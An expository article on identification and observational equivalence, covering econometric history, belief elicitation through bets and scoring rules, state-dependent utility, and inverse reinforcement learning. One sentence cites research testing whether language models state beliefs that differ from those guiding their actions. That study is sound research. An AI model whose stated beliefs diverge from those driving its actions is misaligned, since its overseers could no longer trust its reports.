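# Observational equivalence and the limits on learning what a model believes

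## What does it mean to say that evidence cannot settle what an agent believes?

Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict exactly the same observations, so collecting more observations of the same kind cannot help an observer choose between them. The theory of identification, developed mostly in econometrics (the branch of economics that fits models to data), covers when this happens and which further evidence would distinguish the explanations. It bears on beliefs because nobody observes a belief directly. An observer sees the actions of an agent, whether a person, an idealised decision maker or an AI system, and those actions depend on what the agent wants as well as on what it believes.

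Suppose an agent travels to the same town every day. Arriving by the short route is worth 10 to it, but that route crosses a bridge, and if the bridge fails, the agent never arrives and gets 0. The long road always reaches the town, but arriving that way is worth 2 less. The agent takes the long road every day.

One explanation is that the agent thinks the bridge fails half the time. This agent, A, values the bridge at 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the long road at 10 − 2 = 8. Another explanation is that the agent thinks the bridge is perfectly safe but enjoys the long road, which adds 3 to the road's value. This agent, B, values the bridge at 10 and the long road at 10 − 2 + 3 = 11. Both take the long road, and they behave identically as long as nothing changes. Then an engineer load-tests the bridge in front of them, and both become certain that it is sound. A now values the bridge at 10 and the long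 road at 8, so it switches to the bridge. B already thought the bridge was safe, so it still values the long road more, at 11 to the bridge's 10, and keeps taking it.

### Hypotheses, access and the identified set

A *hypothesis* fully specifies what is hidden, which in this example is a probability p that the bridge holds and an enjoyment e of the long road. *Access* is what the observer can see and what they can change. Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* under a given access if they predict the same distribution of everything observable with that access. A and B are equivalent for an observer who only watches, but not for one who can arrange a load test.

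The *identified set* contains every value of the hidden quantity that would remain possible if the observer had unlimited data under that access. A quantity is *point-identified* if this set has a single member, and *partially identified* if it has several members but excludes some values. In the example, the bridge is worth 10p and the road 8 + e, so, ignoring ties, an agent that always takes the road must have e greater than 10p − 8. This excludes some pairs (p, e), such as a traveller with no taste for the road who thinks the bridge is 90% safe, but leaves others possible, so the pair is partially identified. The data rule out no value of the belief p alone, because for every p between 0 and 1 some e would keep the agent on the road.

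The load test separates A from B only because they were the only candidates. Suppose instead that p and e can take any values. If the agent switches to the bridge after the test, the observer can conclude that e is below 2 and that p was below 1. The agent therefore had some doubt about the bridge, but the observer can't tell how much. Even a traveller with p = 0.99 and e = 1.95 takes the road before the test (9.95 against 9.9) and the bridge after it. If the agent doesn't switch, the observer learns that e is above 2 but nothing about p, because an agent who likes the road that much would take it whatever it thought of the bridge.

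It helps if the observer can instead charge a toll on the long road. Agent C below thinks the bridge holds 80% of the time and, like B, gets 3 units of value from enjoying the road. Each cell lists the value of taking the bridge, then the value of taking the road.

| Agent | Nothing changed | Bridge shown to be sound | Toll of 2 on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (p = 0.5, e = 0) | 5 against 8: road | 10 against 8: bridge | 5 against 6: road |
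| B (p = 1, e = 3) | 10 against 11: road | 10 against 11: road | 10 against 9: bridge |
| C (p = 0.8, e = 3) | 8 against 11: road | 10 against 11: road | 8 against 9: road |

An agent abandons the road when the toll passes 8 + e − 10p. That threshold is 1 for B and 3 for both A and C, so no toll can distinguish A from C. Tolls alone point-identify e − 10p, but not e or p separately. Dufour and Hsiao (2008) give a purely statistical example in their economics dictionary entry, *identification*. Draws from a normal distribution with mean μ₁ − μ₂ identify the difference but not μ₁ or μ₂, because infinitely many pairs of numbers have that difference.

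Tolls and the load test together reveal both e and p. After the test, the threshold is e − 2, which gives e. The test lowers the threshold by 10(1 − p), which gives p. For A, the threshold falls from 3 to −2 (the observer would have to pay A to stay on the road), a drop of 5, so p was 0.5. For C, it falls from 3 to 1, so p was 0.8.

This calculation assumes that the observer knew arrival was worth 10, that the agent maximises expected value, and that the load test changed the agent's opinion of the bridge but not its enjoyment of the road. The last condition makes the test an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one variable that leaves the other mechanisms as they were. If watching the engineers also made the agent fonder of bridges, the calculation would return a wrong p, and the observer would have no sign of the error.

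Every identification claim is relative to the observer's access and to a *hypothesis class*, the set of hypotheses the observer is willing to consider. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) includes both in its definition of an identification problem, which exists when a specified set of assumptions and unlimited observations from a specified sampling process are not enough to determine the thing of interest. Narrowing the class shrinks the identified set. An observer who assumes that nobody enjoys the long road can conclude from watching alone that p is below 0.8, and one who assumes that the agent must be either A or B needs only one load test to tell which.

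In *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) argued that scientific honesty requires researchers to resist the temptation to assume whatever gives an answer. They thought the class of hypotheses should come from prior knowledge of the phenomenon, and possibly from considerations of simplicity, but never from the wish to identify the quantity the researcher cares about. They meant their framework to be general, and the hidden structures they had in mind included psychological ones. They called a hypothesis a "structure" and the class of hypotheses a "model", which can be confusing when the agents are themselves machine-learning models.

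What an observer can learn also depends on what type of data they can collect. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of more than two dozen uses of the term "identification", starts every definition from what an observer could know with unlimited data of the available type. For example, unlimited experiments at chosen temperatures would show how outcomes depend on temperature, but only over the temperatures the laboratory can reach. Similarly, a test of the bridge that would separate A from B doesn't help if nobody can run it.

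### Identification is not estimation

Twenty days on the long road do not show that the agent always takes it. An agent who crosses the bridge at random one day in twenty would still take the long road on all twenty days about 36% of the time (0.95 to the twentieth power). This is a problem of *estimation*, of what a finite sample shows, and more days of observation would solve it. The choice between A and B is a problem of *identification*, which more days would not help solve.

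Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, separated identification problems from problems of statistical inference by supposing that the observer knows the full probability distribution of the observations. Real samples approach this knowledge but never reach it. Whatever the observer still cannot infer from the distribution is an identification problem, and everything else belongs to ordinary statistics. A researcher who mistakes a failure of identification for a shortage of data will collect a larger sample, which makes the estimate of the distribution more precise but leaves the ambiguity unresolved.

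Identification does not guarantee good estimates, either. In the toll experiment, p is point-identified, but if the observer can measure each threshold only to within 1, the drop between the thresholds is uncertain by up to 2, and p by up to 0.2.

Long-road days cannot change a Bayesian observer's odds between A and B, because A and B assign the same probability to every such day. An observer who starts at nine to one in favour of A is still at nine to one after a million such trips, so the final odds come entirely from the prior. Dufour and Hsiao grant that a failure of identification causes no formal difficulty in Bayesian statistics. An observer who starts with a probability for each hypothesis always ends with one, even when the evidence cannot distinguish the hypotheses.

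### Where the idea came from

In 1914 the American economist Henry Moore fitted a "law of demand" for pig iron and found that it sloped upwards, with higher prices when producers sold more iron. Philip Wright, reviewing the book a year later, pointed out that Moore had probably drawn a supply curve. Each year's price and quantity mark the point where that year's supply and demand curves cross. For crops, rainfall shifts supply, so the crossing points run along the demand curve. But good harvests also improve business conditions, which shifts the demand for iron, so the points for iron run along the supply curve. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) recounts how Wright imagined iron producers trusting Moore's result, quadrupling their output in the hope of higher prices, and losing faith in his forecasts.

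Working (1927), in *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?*, gave the influential exposition of the problem, arguing that a curve fitted to prices and quantities approximates demand or supply depending on which of the two varies more. Stock and Trebbi (2003), in *Who Invented Instrumental Variable Regression?*, trace the earliest known solution to an appendix in Wright's 1928 book on tariffs on animal and vegetable oils.

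Koopmans belonged to the Cowles Commission, the economic research group that developed the general theory. His 1949 article shows why data on prices and quantities alone cannot identify the demand and supply equations. It imagines a prankster who knows the true equations and publishes false ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, let demand be q = 12 − 2p and supply q = 3 + p, where q is quantity and p is now the price, each with a random disturbance that averages zero. The prankster adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and gets q = 9 − p, which he announces as demand. He then adds one sixth of demand to five sixths of supply and gets q = 4.5 + 0.5p, which he announces as supply. Both false equations slope the right way, and because they are weighted averages of the true equations, they hold for every observation that satisfies the true ones. Without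 further assumptions about the disturbances, no statistical analysis of any number of observations can show that his equations are false.

The difference between the true and false curves would matter to a government planning a tax. Ignoring the disturbances, the true curves cross at a price of 3 and a quantity of 6, and so do the false ones. If the government taxes sellers 1.5 per unit, the true curves give a quantity of 5, while the false ones give 5.5. As with A and B, the two hypotheses fit everything on record equally well but predict different results when someone intervenes.

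Rainfall can identify the demand equation, but not the supply equation, if it shifts supply, does not enter demand, and is independent of the disturbances in both. Any false demand equation that mixes in some supply would then contain rainfall, so it can be ruled out. For example, a wet season that raises supply to q = 6 + p lowers the price by 1, to 2, and raises the quantity by 2, to 8, which gives the true demand slope of −2. Identifying the supply curve requires something that shifts demand alone, such as consumers' income. Koopmans adds that rain must actually affect supply, since otherwise it reveals nothing about demand. The load test on the bridge works in the same way, by changing one hidden thing and, if all goes well, leaving the other unchanged.

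*Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) gives a test that does not require finding an observationally equivalent hypothesis. It uses the information matrix, which measures how sharply the distribution of the data responds to small changes in the parameters. Under mild conditions, a hypothesis is distinguishable from all its near neighbours exactly when this matrix is nonsingular, meaning that every small change in the parameters affects the distribution. In the toll experiment, raising the probability that the bridge holds by 0.1 and the enjoyment of the road by 1 has no effect, because every threshold stays the same. The test is only local, so a hypothesis can pass it and still be observationally equivalent to a distant one.

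In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) first finds what the data imply with no assumptions about what is missing, then sees how far each assumption narrows the range. Researchers had long treated identification as all or nothing, adding assumptions until they reached a single answer. Suppose an observer sees 80% of an agent's trips, and 90% of those go by the long road. The unseen trips could all have gone by the road or all by the bridge, so the road's true share lies between 72% and 92%. Watching for longer while still seeing only 80% of trips would not tighten those bounds. Assuming that the unseen trips resemble the seen ones would narrow them to exactly 90%, but nothing in the data could refute that assumption. Stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. For beliefs, bounds are often the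 most that an observer can honestly offer, but they can still be useful. For many purposes, it is enough to know that a traveller gives the bridge less than an 80% chance.

### Two senses of "belief"

So far, a belief has meant a probability that explains behaviour. In this sense, A believes the bridge fails half the time if that probability, combined with A's tastes, accounts for the routes A takes and would take. People also use the word for an internal state, in a brain or in the activations of a neural network, that represents the probability and helps produce the behaviour. Philosophers disagree about which of these, if either, belief really is. AI researchers use both senses, and a claim that evidence cannot settle what an agent believes can be true in one sense and false in the other.

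A probability can explain an agent's behavior even if the agent doesn't store it. Imagine a machine with one fixed rule: take the long road unless someone has tested the bridge and found it sound. When there are no tolls, it behaves exactly as A does, both before and after the test. A probability of one half explains its route as well as it explains A's, yet the machine stores no probabilities. Conversely, an agent could store an estimate that the bridge fails half the time but not use it to choose a route. An observer who could inspect the insides of both machines would find the estimate only in the second, and would still have to work out whether it affected the choice of route.

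## Can beliefs be inferred from choices when the agent's values are unknown?

The observer could infer the traveller's belief from the tolls and the load test only by knowing that arrival was worth 10. If arrival is worth an unknown amount V, the load test lowers by V(1 − p) the toll at which the traveller gives up the road. A drop of 5 fits a traveller who values arrival at 10 and gives the bridge a 50% chance of holding, but also one who values arrival at 50 and gives it a 90% chance. A bet might avoid this problem, because money seems to be worth the same whether or not the bridge holds. An observer who offers money on the bridge therefore shouldn't need to know how much the traveller wants to reach the town.

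### Reading probabilities off bets

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti, working separately in the 1920s and 1930s, defined an agent's probabilities by its bets. In their definition, an agent's probability for an event is the highest price it would pay for a bet that returns one unit if the event happens. *Loss Aversion and State-Dependent Linear Utility Functions for Monetary Returns* (Lahiri, 2024) calls this the dominant definition in expected utility theory. For example, someone who will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a bridge fails assigns a 30% probability to the failure. If they also pay 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bridge holds, they spend $1.10 on two tickets that together always return $1, so they are certain to lose 10 cents. Prices avoid sure losses like this exactly when they obey the axioms of probability. *On rereading Savage*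 (2021) treats this theorem as one of the two roots of modern decision theory.

The price of a ticket equals a probability only if each extra cent is worth as much to the agent as the last. The statistician Leonard Savage removed that restriction in 1954. He started from preferences among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every state of the world. To find out whether an agent thinks event E is more likely than event F, the observer lets it choose between winning a prize if E happens and winning the same prize if F happens. Because the prize is the same, the observer doesn't need to know how much the agent wants it. Comparisons with coin tosses then turn the ranking into numbers. If the agent would rather bet on E than on two tosses both landing heads, but would rather bet on one toss landing heads than on E, it gives E a probability between a quarter and a half.

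Savage required preferences to satisfy seven postulates, and two of them matter most here. The third states that if the agent prefers one consequence to another outright, it also prefers it within any event that matters to its choices at all. The fourth states that bets rank events in the same order whichever prize the observer uses. Savage's theorem, as *On rereading Savage* gives it, is that preferences satisfy the postulates if and only if a unique probability measure and a bounded utility function exist such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. (The measure is also non-atomic, which means that any event with positive probability divides into less probable parts.)

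In that theorem, "unique" means unique among explanations in which a consequence has the same utility in every state. Savage's formula contains a single utility function, so the theorem does not cover probabilities paired with a utility function that varies from state to state. To rank two consequences outright, Savage compares an act that yields one in every state with an act that yields the other in every state. Gaifman and Liu call the related assumption that such acts are always available "quite problematic".

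To reveal what an agent believes about an event, a bet must also not affect whether the event happens. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, retells an example from the economist Jacques Drèze. Anyone who offers an archer $100 for missing the target gives him a reason to miss, and so learns little about how good he thinks his aim is.

### The husband who bets on his wife's operation

*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987) describes a case in which the value of the prize depends on the state. A man's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and someone tries to learn what he thinks of her chances by letting him bet on the outcome. In Baccelli's version the man, Mr. Smith, is a surgeon, so his opinion is informative. A sum of money x has utility x for him if his wife lives. If she dies, its utility depends on how her death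 affects him, and Baccelli works through four possibilities.

| Mr. Smith, if she dies | Utility of x if she dies | His probability that she dies | What his bets indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | A ranking of events that changes with the prize |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | She dies with probability 0 |
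| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | She dies with probability 1/3 |

Suppose the cautious husband gives a one in ten chance to some event that can happen only if his wife lives. He values a bet that pays 100 if she dies at 0.5 × √100 = 5, and a bet that pays 100 if the event happens at 0.1 × 100 = 10. When the prize is 9, the two bets are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so his ranking reverses. This violates the fourth postulate, so the observer at least knows that the method has failed. The ascetic husband, who would rather not have money if his wife dies, violates the third.

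The other two husbands satisfy all seven postulates. The devastated one would trade any payment he would receive if she dies for a penny he would receive if she lives, just as he would if he were sure she would live. The downhearted one puts a value of 25 on a bet that pays 100 if she dies and 50 on a bet that pays 100 if she lives, just as he would if he thought survival twice as likely as death. In both cases Savage's method gives a definite but wrong probability, and no one could detect the mistake from the bets.

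Savage replied that the consequence should be described as "$50 and the operation has failed", not just "$50", and that an agent can value this differently from "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Baccelli objects that the method then needs preferences over acts that cannot exist, such as one that delivers "$50 and the operation has succeeded" in every state, including those where it fails. Baccelli also objects that it makes state-dependent utility impossible by definition, although insurance economists find the idea useful and routinely assume it (people may value money differently when they are ill). Savage admitted that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas, 2022, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*).

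### Any belief fits the same bets

Tsakas changes the story to one about a wife whose husband is paralysed by a neurological disease. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year, but nobody else knows her estimate. She would enjoy extra money more if he recovered, because they could spend it together.

Let m be her probability that he recovers, u₁ her utility for money if he does, and u₀ her utility for money if he doesn't. A bet that pays x₁ on recovery and x₀ otherwise is worth

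m·u₁(x₁) + (1 − m)·u₀(x₀).

If we replace m with any other probability n strictly between 0 and 1, and multiply u₁ by m/n and u₀ by (1 − m)/(1 − n), then n cancels and every bet keeps its value. For m = 0.1 and n = 0.5, the factors are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

Suppose the wife gives her husband a 10% chance of recovery, and a dollar is worth 9 to her if he recovers and 1 if he doesn't. A bet that pays $100 if he recovers is worth 0.1 × 900 = 90 to her, and a bet that pays $80 if he doesn't is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72. The rescaled wife gives him a 50% chance, and a dollar is worth 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 to her if he recovers and 1 × 1.8 = 1.8 if he doesn't. She values the same bets at 0.5 × 180 = 90 and 0.5 × 144 = 72. The two women would make the same choices from any menu of bets on his recovery. The real wife's bets satisfy Savage's postulates, but his method would infer a belief of 50% from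 them because it assumes that money has the same utility in both states, as it does for the rescaled wife.

The construction works for any number of states. Baccelli credits the economist Edi Karni with pressing the general version, in which the observer divides the utility in each state by any positive number, multiplies that state's probability by the same number, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The correct uniqueness clause for Savage's theorem is therefore very weak. It says that an event has a positive probability if the agent's choices ever depend on what happens in it, and the bets imply nothing else about the agent's beliefs. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler give axioms within Savage's framework for utilities that vary with the event, and the resulting probabilities are not unique. When rewards accrue over time, a change in the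 beliefs attributed to the agent can also be offset by a change in its values, although watching the agent for longer adds other constraints.

Some theorists don't see this as a problem, because they treat constant utility across states as a convenient normalisation, like choosing where zero goes on a thermometer. They are right that the resulting "probabilities" predict the agent's bets, but people often want to know a belief for some other purpose. Tsakas gives the example of an investor who asks a property expert about future house prices to inform her own decision, not to predict whether the expert will buy a house. Similarly, if doctors consulted the wife about her husband, they would be badly misled by an inferred probability of 50% when she actually believed 10%. The theorists' defence is more convincing to someone who doubts that an agent has any belief beyond the numbers that fit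 its choices, whereas Tsakas assumes that it does.

### A second failure, in a theory without prizes

Savage's observer can attach any prize to any state. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in his book *The Logic of Decision*, worked with less. His agent only ranks propositions, by how much it would welcome the news that each is true, and its own actions are propositions like any others. Each proposition has a probability P and a desirability V, which is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the underlying theorem in 1966. It allows a second kind of trade between belief and value. If P and V fit the agent's ranking, so do

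P′ = P(cV + d) and V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d).

The constants must satisfy ad − bc > 0, and cV + d must be positive for every proposition the agent thinks possible and equal to 1 for one that is certain. The ranking stays the same because V′ rises whenever V does. Both P and the product PV add up across mutually exclusive propositions, so P′, which equals cPV + dP, also adds up as a probability should. P′V′ adds up in the same way, so V′ is still a proper average.

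Suppose P(A) = 0.5, with V = 1 for A and V = −1 for not-A. Take c = 0.5, d = 1, a = 1 and b = 0. Then P′(A) = 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and the values become 1/1.5 = 2/3 for A and −1/0.5 = −2 for not-A. Under the first hypothesis, the agent considers A and not-A equally likely and finds A as good as not-A is bad. Under the second, it considers A likely but finds not-A three times as bad as A is good. The overall desirability of the agent's situation before it learns anything is 0 under both hypotheses.

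The transformation can also change whether the agent treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose agent A from the bridge example gives itself an even chance of taking either route and thinks its choice has no bearing on whether the bridge is sound. With c = 0.1, d = 0.35, a = 1 and b = 0, the desirability of taking the bridge goes from 5 to about 5.9 and that of taking the road from 8 to about 7.0, so the agent still prefers the road. But the probability that the bridge holds is now 62.5% overall, 79% if the agent crosses and 50% if it doesn't. The same ranking therefore fits an agent who treats its own decision to cross as a sign that the bridge is safe. An observer who can rule out any connection between the agent's choice and the bridge's soundness recovers the original belief in this example, because every c other than zero produces one. Savage's framework rules out such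 a connection by assuming that the states are independent of the act.

How much P′ can differ from P depends on the range of desirabilities. In the first example d has to be 1, and cV + 1 has to stay positive for every proposition, including more specific ones that describe particular ways for A to be true. If desirabilities fill the range from −4 to 4, c lies between −0.25 and 0.25, and the probability of A lies between 37.5% and 62.5%. If they run from −100 to 100, the probability of A lies between 49.5% and 50.5%. The probability becomes unique only when desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, because then any c other than zero would make some probability negative. With a lower limit of −4 and no upper limit, the probability of A could still be anything from 50% up to 62.5%.

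This failure is milder than the first because requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 leaves only c undetermined. An observer who knows the agent's true probability for a single proposition can work out c, and therefore all the other probabilities, as long as that proposition is better or worse than the agent's overall prospects. The wife's bets, by contrast, leave one number undetermined for each state beyond the first.

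### Paying for an accurate report

An observer could also ask the agent what it believes, but the answer may not match the beliefs that guide its actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests language models for this mismatch. Economists usually try to prevent it by paying for accurate answers.

A *scoring rule* pays an agent based on the probability r it reports for an event and whether the event happens. The rule is *proper* if an agent that wants the highest expected payment does best by reporting the probability it actually believes. For example, the quadratic rule pays 100 − 100(1 − r)² if the event happens and 100 − 100r² if it doesn't. Raising r slightly increases the first payment in proportion to 1 − r and reduces the second in proportion to r. The best report for an agent that believes the event has probability m therefore satisfies m(1 − r) = (1 − m)r, which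 gives r = m. A rule that pays the logarithm of the probability the agent reported for the actual outcome is also proper.

The wife, however, cares about what the payments are worth to her. She chooses the report r that makes 0.1 × 9 × (1 − r) equal to 0.9 × 1 × r, which is 0.5. Refining the rule doesn't help, as Tsakas (2021) explains in *Identification of misreported beliefs*. Any scoring rule is a menu of bets and a report is a choice from it, so the rule has the same problem as bets. A *binarized* rule pays in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money. This removes the need to assume that the agent is risk-neutral, but the prize still has to be worth the same in every state. A mechanism that Karni published in 2009 has the same limitation. It measures the known chance of winning that the agent finds exactly as good as a bet on the event. For the wife, a bet that pays $1 if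 he recovers is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. A known chance q of winning $1, whether or not he recovers, is worth q × (0.9 + 0.9), so she finds the two equally good when q = 0.5.

Tsakas proves that one more choice can show the direction of the error. The choice involves an action the experimenter can take to make the event more likely. In the wife's case, this might be paying for a treatment that gives her husband a better chance. After she makes her report under a binarized rule, the experimenter offers her two coin tosses. The first gives her both the prize and the treatment on heads, and neither on tails. The second gives her the prize alone on heads and the treatment alone on tails. Both offer an even chance of the prize and an even chance of the treatment, so how badly she wants the treatment doesn't affect her choice. She takes the first toss because money is worth more to her when recovery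 is more likely. The observer learns that her real belief is below the 50% she reported. The belief is then only partially identified, but that may be enough to tell whether, say, Democrats and Republicans exaggerate their forecasts of an election.

In 1999, Karni had also proposed a mechanism that allows for state-dependent utility. According to Tsakas, it assumes that the agent's utility in each state has a limit, and its estimate gets closer to the real belief as the sums at stake grow indefinitely. An experimenter therefore has to pay out enormous sums or rely on answers about imaginary ones. Karni and Jean-Yves Jaffray proposed treating the state dependence as a hidden payment that the agent receives in some states. The experimenter measures that payment first, then uses ordinary bets. This suits a homeowner betting on house prices, but it is much less plausible for the wife, because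 her stake in her husband's recovery isn't a sum of money.

### Asking what the agent would choose with other beliefs

In 1983, Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed another method, which asks the agent what it would prefer if the states had given probabilities. Suppose that, with her actual beliefs, the wife will exchange a dollar payable if her husband stays paralysed for a dollar payable if he recovers. The observer then asks what she would do if she thought he had a 50% chance of recovery. She says she would give up nine dollars payable if he stays paralysed for one payable if he recovers. Her values are the same in both answers, so the ninefold change in the rate comes from the change in belief alone. The supposed odds of recovery were 1 to 1, so her actual odds must be 1 to 9, or a 10% chance.

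A theorem by Karni and Schmeidler uses lotteries over combinations such as "recovered, with $50". The lottery fixes the probability of recovery, so the agent's own opinion of it doesn't affect her choices, which reveal only her utilities. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* shows that her preferences over these lotteries and over ordinary bets together yield a probability if each set satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility and the two agree about what is better within any one state. Baccelli shows that this recovers the beliefs of the cautious, ascetic and downhearted husbands. It can't give a number for the devastated husband's belief, but it shows that he is indifferent because he wouldn't care about money after his wife's death, not because he is sure she will live.

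Nobody can offer the wife these options. She can't choose for her husband to have a 50% chance of recovery, or temporarily adopt a 50% belief that he will recover. Her answers are predictions about what she would choose if she believed something she doesn't, and the method assumes both that these predictions are accurate and that her values would stay the same. Baccelli accepts this limitation and argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond actual choices. This is awkward for economists who officially accept only actual choices as evidence.

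### Watching choices after new information

Real evidence such as a medical test can't replace the imagined belief, because the real wife and the rescaled wife make the same bets after seeing it, however strong it is. Suppose a test comes back positive for 80% of patients who will recover and 20% of those who won't. A positive result multiplies the odds of recovery by 4. The real wife's odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, but she bets as though they were 4:1 because money is worth nine times as much to her if her husband recovers. The rescaled wife's odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, and she makes the same bets.

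The two women do differ in how often they expect a positive result: the real wife expects one 26% of the time (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), and the other woman 50% of the time. In 2019 the economist Jay Lu built a theory of identification on choice frequencies of this sort, using what Tsakas describes as random choices under different information structures. In this example, the observer would have to count, across many comparable cases, how often the agent bets like someone who has just seen a positive result. Positive results would also have to arrive as often as the agent expects. If the wife is too pessimistic, the frequency of positive tests reflects the patients' real prospects, and the observer learns nothing from it about her error.

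### Asking about something in which the agent has no stake

*Belief Identification by Proxy* (Tsakas, 2026, *Review of Economic Studies*) presents the newest of these remedies, which goes back to ordinary bets but changes what they are about. The observer finds a second variable, the *proxy*, that is connected to the husband's recovery but makes no difference to the wife once she knows whether he has recovered.

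In Tsakas's first example, a husband in a drug trial has a 50% chance of getting an experimental drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. His wife knows these odds but not which one he got, and he doesn't know he is in a trial.

1. The observer asks her how likely it is that he got the drug, supposing that he recovers. A scoring rule pays her for this answer only if he does recover. Money is worth 9 to her in that case whichever treatment he had, so the rule gives her no reason to distort the answer. Say she answers 80%.
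2. The observer asks the same question supposing that he stays paralysed, and pays her only in that case. Say she answers 40%.
3. Her two answers have to average out to the 50% she was told. If q is her probability that he recovers now that he is in the trial, then 0.8q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.5, so q = 0.25.
4. This is higher than her original belief because he may have had the drug. What the observer wants is her probability of recovery given the placebo, which by Bayes' rule is 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.10.

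That is her original 10%, since a placebo changes nothing. We can also calculate from the same numbers that her probability of recovery given the drug is 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 40%.

A suitable trial will rarely be running, but the proxy can be much easier to arrange. Tsakas suggests telling the wife that a doctor has predicted her husband's recovery, and that there is a 50% chance that this doctor is a charlatan whose diagnoses are pure noise. Once she knows how her husband is, she has no reason to care whether the doctor was a charlatan. Her belief about his recovery, conditional on the doctor being a charlatan, is the belief she had before she heard the prediction. The calculation is then the same as in the previous case.

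Bets on recovery and treatment together would still fit many combinations of belief and value if her utilities could vary freely, but two extra pieces of information rule this out. The first is the assumption that she doesn't care about the treatment once she knows the result, which makes her conditional answers trustworthy. The second is her probability for the proxy, which the observer knows, having announced it to her, and which fixes how much weight recovery and paralysis must have. The proxy resembles the rainfall that identified the demand curve, which had to affect supply without entering demand, and Tsakas himself draws the comparison with instrumental variables. He points out that an observer can choose the proxy after seeing what the agent has at stake, whereas anyone using a standard scoring rule has to assume from the start that the agent has no stake in the event itself.

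The assumption is often reasonable, but an observer cannot confirm it from the bets. If the drug had lasting side effects, the wife would care which treatment her husband had even after he recovered, and her answers would again reflect both her beliefs and her values. She must also believe the announced 50% and reason by Bayes' rule, although Tsakas describes a correction for people who don't follow the rule, provided the observer can measure how they update. Finally, she must want money whether her husband recovers or stays paralysed. If his staying paralysed would leave her as devastated as the third Mr. Smith, she has no reason to answer carefully about that case.

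The proxy also needs to be informative. If her true answers are 80% and 40%, recording the second as 40.5% changes the estimate of her belief only from 10% to 9.6%. If the drug barely works and her true answers are 52% and 49%, they imply a belief of 32%, but the same half-point error, recording 49.5% instead of 49%, lowers the estimate to 19%.

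## Does watching an agent over time separate its beliefs from its goals?

The remedies for state-dependent utility all require the observer to offer the agent something, such as a bet, a coin toss or an imaginary choice. An observer who can only watch might hope that a long record of decisions would make up for this, since each decision depends on what the agent expects to happen next. Two fields have studied how much an observer can learn from such a record. Economists call the subject *dynamic discrete choice* and use it to predict how people would respond to changes such as a new tax. Machine-learning researchers call it *inverse reinforcement learning* and use it to work out what people want from what they do, often so that a machine can pursue the same aims. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, describes a Google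 Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips.

### Counting the unknowns

Both fields use the same model. At each step the agent is in a state s from a set S, and it picks an action a from a set A. It receives a reward r(s,a) and expects to move to each next state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). Its discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. The value of an action is

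Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where V(s′) is the value of being in s′ and choosing well from then on. The agent picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so the log odds between two actions equal the difference between their Qs.

The two fields explain this randomness differently. In the economists' version, the agent always takes the best action, but its tastes fluctuate in ways the observer can't see. In the machine-learning version, the agent randomises on purpose because the model rewards it for varied choices. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two versions, suitably scaled, predict the same behaviour, so they are observationally equivalent.

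Unlimited watching gives the observer the agent's policy π(a|s), the probability of each action in each state. The probabilities in a state add up to 1, so the policy contains |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. The hidden quantities are one discount factor, |S||A| rewards and |S||A|(|S| − 1) independent transition probabilities, which makes 1 + |S|²|A| in total. With three states and two actions, the observer has 3 numbers from which to infer 19. (Rawat and Rust print a slightly different total, 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|, which comes to 22. It appears to count transition probabilities that the others already determine, and to leave out one reward per state.)

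A theorem shows how little the policy excludes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start from any policy that gives every action some chance, and from any values V for the states. The reward

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

then makes that policy optimal. They treat the transitions as known, but the formula works whatever transitions we put into it. An observer can therefore attribute any beliefs at all to the agent and still find a reward that fits. If we set V to zero everywhere, p drops out and the reward is just log π(a|s). An agent with that reward would behave as observed whatever it believed about the consequences of its actions.

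### What stays hidden when the beliefs are known

Suppose the observer somehow knows p and β. With three states and two actions, there are still six unknown rewards and three observed numbers. In 1999 the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the ambiguity that remains. If a reward r explains the behaviour, so does

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + βE[h(s′)] − h(s)

for any function h that assigns a number to each state. They called this *potential-based reward shaping*. It leaves behaviour unchanged because the extra terms cancel along any path: the agent gains βh(s′) on the way into a state and loses h(s′), discounted by β, at the next step. All that remains is −h of the starting state, which no plan can alter. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that no other ambiguity exists, so the identified set for the reward has exactly one free number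 per state.

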